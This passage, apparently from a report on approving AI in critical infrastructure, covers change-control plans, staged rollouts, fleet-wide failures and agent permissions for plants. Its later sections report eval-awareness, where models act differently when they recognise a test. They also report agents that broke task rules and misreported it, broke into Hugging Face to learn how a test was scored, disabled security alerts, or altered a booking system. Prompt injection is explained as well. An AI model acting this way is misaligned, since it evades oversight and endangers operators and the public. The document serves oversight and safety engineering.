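Medical regulators have developed an alternative to approving every version separately. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer of a device that contains AI submits a plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Some other modifications still need a new submission.

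A similar plan for the tank camera might let the depot retrain the model on new pictures from the same type of camera. Each version could miss at most one full tank in a thousand, with separate limits for night, rain and fog. Using a different type of camera or letting the model close the valve itself would need new approval.

Every version should face the same fixed limit on the share of full tanks it may miss. If each version could miss 0.1 percentage points more than the one before, ten updates could add a whole percentage point without breaking the rule. The depot will also need to replace its test pictures from time to time, as with any test set that developers use repeatedly.

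Regression tests check whether a new version still gets right what the old version got right. Comparing total scores isn't enough, because a model with fewer mistakes overall can still make new ones. Suppose the old model misses 100 of 10,000 full tanks and the new one misses 80. The new model may have corrected 70 of the old mistakes and made 50 new ones. If all 50 are on pictures taken at night in the rain, the depot has become less safe on wet nights. The team should look at every case that changed from right to wrong before it accepts the new model.

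### How large a first stage has to be

Regression tests cover only situations that someone has collected. A staged release can reveal faults that those tests miss, because the operator installs the new version on a few units first and watches how they perform. The 3/r rule gives the total operating time needed in this first stage, where r is the fault rate per hour. If a fault appears once in 10,000 hours of operation, the units together need about 30,000 hours for a 95% chance of showing it at least once.

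| Fault appears once in | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 12.5 days | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 125 days | 12.5 days | 30 hours |
| 1,000,000 hours | 34 years | 3.4 years | 125 days |

These times assume that the units run day and night, that they encounter the conditions that trigger the fault, and that somebody notices when it appears.

Releasing an update to more units in the first stage exposes a fault sooner, but it also lets the fault do more damage while engineers respond. If they need two days to recognise the problem and stop the software, a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours of operation will appear about 14 more times in a fleet of 3,000 units. In a first stage of 100 units, it will appear again in about one of every two such releases.

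A fault in Waymo's robotaxis shows how much a first stage can miss. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Only the prediction method was new, so an engineer who tested it alone might have found nothing wrong.

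Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first event it knows of came on 22 September. It linked 12 police citations to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, when up to 3,067 cars were running the software. That is roughly one citation per 13,000 days of driving by a single car. At that rate, a first stage of 100 cars would have had about a 10% chance of producing a citation in two weeks, and would have needed more than a year to reach a 95% chance. But citations undercount the fault, and the first known event didn't lead to one. Staff could have found the fault much sooner by searching the cars' recordings for times they passed school buses.

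Operators can also run a new version in shadow mode, where it receives live data but controls nothing. Engineers can then examine every case where its output differs from the old version's. They can do this across the whole fleet without exposing anyone to the new version's mistakes, but they can't see how other drivers would have reacted if the new version had been in control.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a self-driving car maker that wants to change certain approved operating parameters to submit an updated safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles. A failure-free test of that length shows only that failures happen less than about once in 8,300 miles. It would expose a gross mistake, but the safety case has to address rarer failures.

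### Rolling back

If the first stage of an update goes badly, the operator can roll back by reinstalling the previous version. This is safe only if the old version still works with everything around it. Other software may have changed since, and an old model may have become less accurate as conditions changed. A device that crashed under the new version may also be unable to receive the old one. Operators should rehearse a rollback before they need one.

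Restricting where and when a system operates can be faster than fixing the fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day, keeping all 3,791 driverless cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. The cars still had the same weakness, so their safety depended on predicting where and when roads would flood.

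### Simultaneous failure before AI

How often each copy fails doesn't determine how many fail together. Suppose 100 fuel depots each lose their control system on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, one depot is down about every ten days, and more than five are almost never down at once. If the depots share one system, all 100 go down together about once in three years. In both cases the depots lose a combined total of about 37 days of operation a year, but a region that can manage with five depots down may run out of fuel if all 100 are.

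Conventional software caused failures this large and this fast long before trained models did. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old, unused code. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes, according to Srivastava and Sah. US regulators later found that a technician had updated only seven of eight servers, and that a setting used by the new program switched on the old code on the eighth. Engineers responded by removing the new program from the other seven, which spread the fault to all of them because incoming orders still used the new setting.

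Srivastava and Sah estimate that better testing, staged release and rollback procedures would have cut the expected loss to $45 million, assuming these measures reduced the chance of a faulty deployment from 98% to 10%. They calculated the 98% from the size of the loss and chose the 10%, so the result illustrates their formula more than it measures the value of staged release.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, programs that each worked as designed made one another's behaviour worse. A fund manager's program was selling 75,000 share-index futures at a rate that depended on trading volume. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% before recovering most of the loss within minutes. Analysts still disagree about how much the selling program contributed. Staged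 release of any one program would probably not have revealed the danger, which came from how the programs interacted.

The fall in futures stopped after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. US regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too fast, and later replaced them with limits on how far a price could move from its recent average. They also tightened the rules for halting the whole market, which now pauses when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. These halts protect the whole market whichever program is at fault, because they respond to prices. They can also cause trouble, as on 24 August 2015, when more than 1,200 pauses in individual shares and funds made it hard for traders to work out what some of the funds were worth.

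The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is closer to what might happen with a widely used model. The company's security software ran deep inside Windows and regularly received new data for recognising attacks. One data file made the software look for a 21st value where it had only 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many crashed again whenever they restarted and could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

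Before the outage, CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its program but sent data files to everyone at once. It began staging the data files afterward. A model's weights are also stored as data, so a plant that stages its program updates should stage new weights too. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should assess the risk from distributing updates and subtract it from the total risk they allow. If a depot is allowed one serious spill in 10,000 years, and bad updates alone would cause one in 20,000 years, all other causes combined can add no more than one in 20,000 years.

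### Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

The best-documented fleet-wide failures involving AI come from robotaxis. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars began stopping at dark traffic lights. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters. SFCTA puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. But Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* puts the company's Bay Area fleet at more than 800, so SFCTA may have counted some cars more than once.

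Waymo's driving software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the company says its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully on the day of the San Francisco outage. But the cars sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm the decision, and the outage made many of them do so at once, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request every ten hours and each answer takes a minute. Two people could handle those requests. If a blackout makes each car send a request every ten minutes, the company needs 100 people.

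Waymo set up these confirmation checks during early deployment, when it had far fewer cars. The check may have been sensible for each car, but it made the whole fleet depend on one team of people. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company declined to tell city officials how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't judge how it would cope with an earthquake. New California rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to CDLLife.

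On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police did not say whether the malfunction was in a trained model, ordinary software or a network connection. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide, which also affected Baidu's competitors.

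In both cities the cars stopped when they were unsure, as designers often intend. One stopped car is usually a nuisance, but a hundred can trap passengers in traffic and block ambulances. An approver should therefore ask whether a system's fallback state is still safe when every unit enters it at once. For robotaxis, the approver might require that each car be able to leave the traffic lane without help from a network or a remote worker.

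### One correction for every car

An advantage of a shared fault is that one correction can reach every copy. Electrek (2026) describes Waymo's flooding recall as functionally equivalent to a bug fix sent to all vehicles simultaneously, with no owners to contact and no cars left unrepaired for years. According to Waymo's filings, its school-bus correction reached all 3,067 cars in 12 days, between 5 and 17 November 2025.

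Whether the corrections worked is less clear.

| Problem | Cars recalled | Waymo's response | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Update to every car by 17 November 2025 | Most recorded incidents came after the update |
| Entering flooded fast roads | 3,791 | Restrictions on 20 April 2026 | Service paused in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Restrictions in April and May, update to every car by 29 June 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes again in November |

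In November 2026, US regulators opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update was adequate, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

The construction-zone problem was harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Engineers should expect such clusters when cars run identical software. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved how the cars recognise construction zones, and began returning them to freeways on 25 June.

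Then three cars entered a closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and on 11 November California banned Waymo from all the state's freeways (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the US and issued two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for police hand signals. On 20 November it was still working on the fix for closed lanes (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The two recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

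Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus or closed-lane cases, and its overall injury record remains much better than that of human drivers. But the repeated incidents suggest that a regulator shouldn't close a recall as soon as every car has the new software. The regulator could wait until the fleet has encountered enough school buses or closed lanes without a violation, using the 3/r rule to set the number.

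### Depending on the same supplier

A robotaxi company knows how many of its cars run the same software, but there may be no one who knows how many power stations or waterworks depend on the same model. Each plant buys its own equipment, and products with different names may use the same supplier's model. If the supplier withdrew that model or issued a faulty update, it could affect every plant that uses it, even if each plant had a sound assurance case.

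RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a project by RAND Europe and Britain's AI Security Institute to develop a way to monitor how far essential services rely on AI, what makes that reliance fragile, and how well prepared operators are to manage a failure and recover. The sources of fragility include dependence on a few vendors and loss of staff skills. The researchers are studying energy and water in detail, with additional work on food and telecommunications. They haven't published findings yet, and they say knowledge of where infrastructure operators use AI is currently limited.

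Regulators could limit how many sites depend on one model, but some sites would then have to use a less accurate one. Suppose the best model for reading tank levels misses 1% of full tanks and the next best misses 2%. If 50 of 100 depots have to use the second model, the average rises to 1.5%, which is half as many misses again. In return, a fault in either model can affect only 50 depots. Each supplier also needs its own safety evidence, and collects operating experience half as fast because it serves half the depots. Using two models may also protect the depots less than expected, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

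Limiting the size of robotaxi fleets could put more human drivers on the road. According to Waymo's figures, each million miles driven by people rather than by Waymo's cars adds about three crashes with injuries. A city might accept those crashes to keep its streets passable in a blackout, but it would probably do better to require operators to have enough remote staff and a way to get stranded cars off the road.

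Making sure each site can run without the model is often cheaper than adding a second AI supplier. A depot that keeps its float switches and can return to conventional control needs spare equipment and regular drills. Its owner may still be reluctant to pay for these, because much of the benefit goes to the region's fuel supply instead of the depot. Regulators therefore have a good reason to require a fallback where many sites share a model.

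Regulators could also require suppliers to update neighbouring sites on different days. This causes almost no harm for routine improvements, but it delays urgent corrections. If a supplier takes four weeks to reach every depot, some will run with a known fault for that long. For a serious fault, the supplier could use a faster schedule that still begins with a few sites, and the remaining depots could switch to conventional control until the correction arrives.

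## Deciding what language models and agents may control

A bad update can make a camera model misread a tank's level, but the model can still only output a tank level. A language model connected to the same control system could do far more, because it answers any question and can use any software it can access. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions with software tools, such as searching files or sending commands. An approver has to decide what such a system may access and control before asking how accurate it is.

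### Why a general-purpose model is harder to approve

Hazard analysis starts with a system's intended use, which the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore leave the early steps, from describing the environment to validating the requirements, to whoever builds the application. A water company that buys a chatbot to search its manuals can analyze the hazards of that use, but its analysis won't cover an operator asking the chatbot how much chlorine to add.

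The inputs are also open-ended. Pictures of a tank vary more than anyone can test too, but they are all used to answer one question, and engineers can sort them by light, weather and lens. Nobody has a comparable list of conditions for text. Two operators who word the same question differently may get different advice. An operator who asks the same question twice may also get different advice, because a language model's output is partly random.

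Text that a language model reads can also mislead it, because the model receives both its instructions and its data as text and has no reliable way to keep them apart. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email, web page or document that the model will read. A controller that reads a pressure sensor receives only a number, which cannot change the controller's task. Older software had a similar weakness when it ran text from web forms as database commands, but programmers learned to keep the text separate from the commands. For language models, some companies concede that a complete fix may never exist, according to InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026).

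An agent may also take actions that nobody listed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies, gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which disables security updates to avoid restarts. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports a real case from August 2026, in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for a user altered the booking system, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

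Giving an AI agent general access to a system undermines System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which engineers work out when each control action would be unsafe and so need a list of the actions. Engineers can restore the list by giving the agent a few specific commands instead. For example, an agent that can only start or stop three named pumps has six actions to analyse.

### The December 2025 guidance

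The fullest official advice on AI in plants came in December 2025 from CISA and ASD's ACSC, with partner agencies in the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It covers operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, and following it is voluntary. The agencies set out four principles:

1. Understand AI. Owners should learn how AI can fail in a plant, check how the developer secured it, and train staff to question its output.
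2. Consider whether AI suits the task. An established technology may do the job with less risk. Owners also need to control who can see their data and find out what AI their suppliers have built in.
3. Establish governance and assurance. Someone has to be responsible for each part of the system. Testing should begin on equipment set aside for it and reach the working plant last.
4. Embed oversight and failsafes. Owners should list every AI component and whatever depends on it, log inputs and outputs, and set thresholds at which the plant goes back to running without AI.

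The second principle matters because a plant can acquire a language model without choosing one. Suppliers now ship devices with built-in AI, some of which need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise owners to use contracts that require suppliers to give details of these AI features and let owners turn them off.

They illustrate the principle with a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Success would mean 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only risk they list is replacing parts too early. A missed failure could be worse if the plant had cut routine inspections because of the forecasts, so an approver should ask about both errors.

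To show where AI fits, the agencies use the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's equipment and networks into layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Typical or possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Supplies data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models spot anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
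| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | Predictive models warn of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Models forecast maintenance needs and make recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents improve office work, and other AI looks for security threats |

Predictive models typically work in layers 0 to 3, and language models in layers 4 and 5, sometimes on data copied out of the plant. This describes common practice and doesn't forbid putting a language model on an operator's screen. The agencies are firmer in their list of risks, writing that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false answers.

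They don't define "safety decision." A model that closes a valve at a pressure limit clearly makes one. A model that ranks 20 alarms for an operator may make one too, if the operator has time to deal with only the first three.

The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI a standing connection back in. This is a strong protection against misleading text, because even a misled model can't send commands to the plant if it has no route in.

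### A line drawn by suppliers

The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body that writes standards, published a different proposal in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). The paper came from a working group of mostly control-system suppliers, including Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric, and is not an official ISA position. It draws a "bright line" based on the type of AI and how much harm the controlled system could do.

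Under the proposal, generative AI, which includes language models, could never act alone in systems of high or medium criticality. It could advise, but a human "command broker" would make each decision. In systems of low criticality, it could take limited actions by itself. Other kinds of machine learning could act alone at all three levels, even in nuclear safety systems.

The group justifies the distinction by arguing that engineers can test machine learning because it is deterministic: the same input always gives the same output. This is a weak basis for the distinction. The two-weight camera model described earlier was deterministic and still misread full tanks at noon. Developers can also remove most of the randomness from a language model without making its answers to new questions easier to predict. The group also describes machine learning as adjusting itself during use, which means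 the same input could later give a different output.

The proposal is therefore too strict about randomness and too lenient about opaque models. ISO/IEC TR 5469 and EASA are stricter about opaque models in critical functions. The December guidance is also more cautious than the proposal, and advises limiting active control by any AI without a human in the loop.

A human command broker may also fail to catch a forecasting error. In one of ISA's own fictional cases, an AI assistant uses a machine-learning forecast to recommend a power limit for an electric-car charging station. The operator sets that limit, the station overloads its supply line, and the area loses power. The forecast was wrong, and it came from the kind of AI that the proposal would allow to act alone. ISA's fictional investigators recommend automatic checks against live grid measurements. Without separate information of this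 kind, a human decision adds little protection, because operators easily come to rely on a model's advice.

Operators seem cautious in practice, though the evidence is limited. The Finnish trade publication ETN reports that, in a survey of industrial networks by the IT supplier Advania, AI helps staff monitor networks, find problems and plan changes, but people nearly always make the decisions. They want to know what the AI proposes, why, and what could go wrong. Timo Lindfors, who runs Advania's network business, says an AI should also have to present a plan for reversing a change before making it. He knew of no Finnish industrial site where AI altered the network without human approval.

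That view comes from a single supplier and covers only one country. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them unrestricted access.

### Models that recognise tests

A pressure switch responds to a proof test as it would to a real rise in pressure. All the earlier calculations from test results assume this. Conventional software violates this assumption only if somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did when they wrote software that detected emissions tests.

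Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, often recognise tests without anyone having programmed them to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that newer models are better at spotting inconsistencies and invented data, so they may recognise tests that seemed realistic to earlier models. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

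*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They did worse even though they mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones.

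Whether models obeyed warnings depended on what they guessed the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about obeying warnings obeyed them 61% of the time, compared with only 23% for models that guessed it was about resisting planted instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were in a test, the results didn't change significantly, but naming the right purpose or a wrong one shifted the results strongly in opposite directions.

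The second group is worrying for a plant. A genuine note reading "do not start pump 3, maintenance in progress" is an instruction in text, just as a planted one is. Training a model to resist planted instructions might make it more likely to ignore genuine ones. The study doesn't show that this happens in plants, and it matched tests to real cases only approximately. The possibility is still a good reason to protect maintenance staff with a physical lock on the pump's power supply, which works even if the model ignores the note.

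The 3/r rule is also less reliable if a model recognises the tests. Even thousands of passes in a row may then reveal little about how it behaves in service, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

### Agents that exceed their access

A conventional controller may fail, but it acts only through its existing connections and won't search for a password to another system. Several reports from 2026 describe AI agents that went beyond what their operators allowed.

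Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five broke the rules of some tasks to reach the goal, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). More capable models did not break rules more often, which AISI attributes to differences in training. When asked afterwards, the models both identified their behaviour and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't believe they were trying to deceive anyone.

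In a separate AISI test, agents took sustained action against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring. In another of these incidents, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

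These were tests of hacking skill, so they gave agents unusual reasons and opportunities to break in. But OpenAI has described an agent that switched off security alerts during ordinary internal use, Infobae reports. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it took this to include the alerts. An agent running an industrial plant could similarly switch off alarms if told not to disturb the night shift.

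Agents that exceed their access can also undermine layers of protection, because the layers' failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. In the earlier example, one demand in ten years on a shutdown that fails 1% of the time led to an accident about once in 1,000 years. If an agent causes those demands and has also disabled the shutdown in one case in ten, accidents happen about once in 92 years. A safeguard therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, with no shared passwords and no network route between the two.

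A written instruction such as "never change the trip settings" doesn't provide that separation, because it works only if the agent interprets it correctly and follows it. Plants already use controls such as personal logins, locked cabinets and a second person's approval because people might misunderstand or evade a rule. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and preventing it from changing those permissions or editing the logs. US agencies have also listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

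### The case for allowing more

Newer models may be making some of these worries outdated. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and explicitly tentative test in which Anthropic's newest public model took forbidden shortcuts in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. In most of the test environments, the newest model took almost none.

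However, some of the improvement may depend on the model recognising that it is being tested. In one environment, the model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. For the previous version, the same line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). An approver who saw only the 7% figure would have underestimated the 34% rate by a factor of about five.

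More encouragingly, OpenAI found that its models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in the test, and that those scoring better in the test also tended to do better in real use. Tests can therefore still help a plant choose between models, but they are much less useful for estimating a failure rate for an assurance case.

The other argument is that excluding language models means giving up useful help. ISA suggests that a model could help a nuclear plant's technical adviser assess an emergency quickly, or let staff discuss a machine's condition using thousands of hours of operating data. ISA gives no measurements of these benefits, but the argument is plausible.

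Suppose a pump that refills a town's reservoir fails when the reservoir holds five hours of supply. If staff take three hours to find the fault and three to repair it, the town has no water for an hour. A model that finds the fault in one hour would prevent the outage. If the model takes an hour to give a wrong answer and staff spend two more hours following it before starting their own search, the outage lasts four hours. The model would shorten the average outage only if it were right more than 75% of the time.

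In this example, the model needs the pump's data, the manuals and the repair records, but it doesn't need to control anything because the staff do everything else. Faster diagnosis is therefore a good reason to let language models read and advise, but a poor reason to let them act.

### Permissions for a water plant

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise sorting an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. A water plant following this advice could set four levels of permission.

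| Permission | Example | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Search manuals and copies of pump data | The model leaks plant details or repeats planted text | A one-way link out of the plant, and no passwords for its controls |
| Advise | Suggest that a pump bearing is failing | Staff act on a convincing mistake | Staff check a separate instrument before acting |
| Act reversibly | Switch from one supply pump to its spare | The agent stops both pumps or keeps switching them | A separate program accepts only listed commands within limits, and an operator can undo them |
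| Act irreversibly | Change the chlorine dose or delete records | Unsafe water reaches customers, or evidence disappears | The agent has no access to these commands, and a person carries them out using the ordinary controls |

The last row is stricter than the agencies' advice, which would let an agent carry out a high-impact action once a human approves it. Requiring the person to enter the command makes it harder to approve a request without reading it. It also prevents a misled agent from issuing the command itself.

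A change to the chlorine dose can be irreversible even though an operator can reset the dose in seconds, because nobody can recall water that customers have already drunk. Suppose the pipes and tanks between the dosing point and the first customer hold 900 cubic metres. At night, when 600 cubic metres leave the plant each hour, the water takes 90 minutes to arrive. At a morning peak of 2,000 cubic metres an hour, it takes 27 minutes. If staff need 30 minutes to detect a wrong dose and close the outlet, they can stop the water in time at night but not during the morning peak, so it is safer to treat the change as irreversible all day.

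The third row needs the most care. A language model probably belongs in class III, so under TR 5469 it should not influence a safety function, even indirectly. The plant should allow only commands that can't cause a trip or make trips more frequent, even if the agent sends them in the worst possible order. For the pumps, the separate program could block any command to stop one until the other is running, and limit switches per hour so that repeated starts don't damage the motors.

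Lindfors expects companies to loosen such limits as AI proves reliable. A plant could begin by having the agent propose pump changes while operators make them. By the 3/r rule, 300 proposals in a row without a harmful one would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are harmful, as long as the proposals cover the conditions the agent will face. Proposals made during real work are better evidence than staged tests because they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. The count must restart when the supplier changes the model.

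## Choosing legal requirements and learning from incidents

ASD's ACSC and its partners can advise a water company not to let an AI agent control the chlorine dose, but they can't force the company to follow that advice. Legislators and regulators decide which safeguards are compulsory. They also decide who has to report a failure and who may examine the model afterwards, which affects how much other plants can learn from the failure.

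### Three ways to write the rules

Suppose an AI model uses camera images to decide when to close a fuel tank's inlet valve. A regulator could keep the existing rules unchanged, which require the depot to prevent overflows to a set standard but let it choose the equipment. The regulator could instead add AI requirements to those rules, such as testing the model on images taken at night. Or a legislature could pass a separate AI law that covers both this model and software that ranks job applicants.

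The case for keeping the existing rules is that a spill does the same damage whether a float switch or a neural network caused it. A rule about spills still applies when the technology changes, and nobody has to argue about whether a product counts as AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* also warns of symbolic compliance, in which organisations carry out risk-management routines for their own sake. A new AI law could add more of these routines.

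Some industrial-security specialists think existing standards already cover AI built into plant equipment. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a former president of ISA, says that plants following the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards should have "little risk from embedded AI". Under these standards, a plant divides its network into zones and blocks traffic between them unless someone has explicitly allowed it. This stops an AI feature in a controller from contacting its supplier over the internet without permission. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation agrees that AI doesn't fundamentally change how plants should manage security.

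They have a good case on security. In an IBM survey that the magazine cites, 97% of the organisations reporting breaches of their AI models or applications lacked proper access controls for AI, which are a familiar safeguard. But if a camera model misreads a full tank in evening light, no rule about network traffic would stop the error, because the model sends an ordinary message to an approved device in its own zone.

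Adding AI requirements to sector rules, as EASA does, keeps the safety target but changes the evidence a company has to provide. An aviation regulator already knows what a stall does to an aircraft, and can judge how much evidence a particular function needs.

A separate AI law makes sense if the same weaknesses appear in every sector. The EU gives this reason for its AI Act, citing unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A separate law can also cover sectors with weak regulators and put duties on model suppliers who are outside, for example, a water regulator's powers.

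European politicians disagree about how much of this law to keep. When the European Parliament debated amendments in June 2026, several groups wanted more simplification, while the Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly gave more time.

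### Safety components under the EU AI Act

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's main requirements for critical systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and how they apply varies by industry.

| Where the AI is used | How the requirements reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
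| Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Directly from the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of lifts, medical devices and some other products that need outside assessment | From the AI Act, as part of the product's usual assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | From requirements that the European Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
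| Civil aviation | From aviation rules that take the AI Act into account | As the EU adopts each rule |

A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The camera model that closes the valve qualifies on both grounds. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

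That exception matters for models at level C, which affect a safety function indirectly. A model that sets the filling rate is meant to optimise deliveries, so its supplier could argue that the high-risk rules don't apply. A regulator might object that the model makes the trip act too often, and the supplier might reply that the trip prevents the danger. The definition doesn't specify how much a guard's protection should count when classifying a model, so regulators should clarify this in guidance.

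The Commission had not adopted its final guidelines on classification by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under the draft, human involvement in a decision doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so a supplier couldn't avoid the rules just by having an operator click "approve".

Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documents and logs, allow for human oversight and make their systems appropriately accurate. The Act sets no maximum failure rate. Sovrano and Masetti pointed out, when the Act was still a draft, that it mostly classifies a system by its use, whereas IEC 61508 derives a SIL from a hazard analysis. A camera model could therefore comply with the Act and still fail too often for SIL 2. Sovrano and Masetti also noted that the Act could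 open infrastructure to AI that the older standards practically forbade. An approver should treat compliance with the Act as additional to the required SIL.

Older systems get an exemption. A supplier that sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption lets plants keep equipment that works, but it could discourage a supplier from correcting a known weakness if the correction would count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act.

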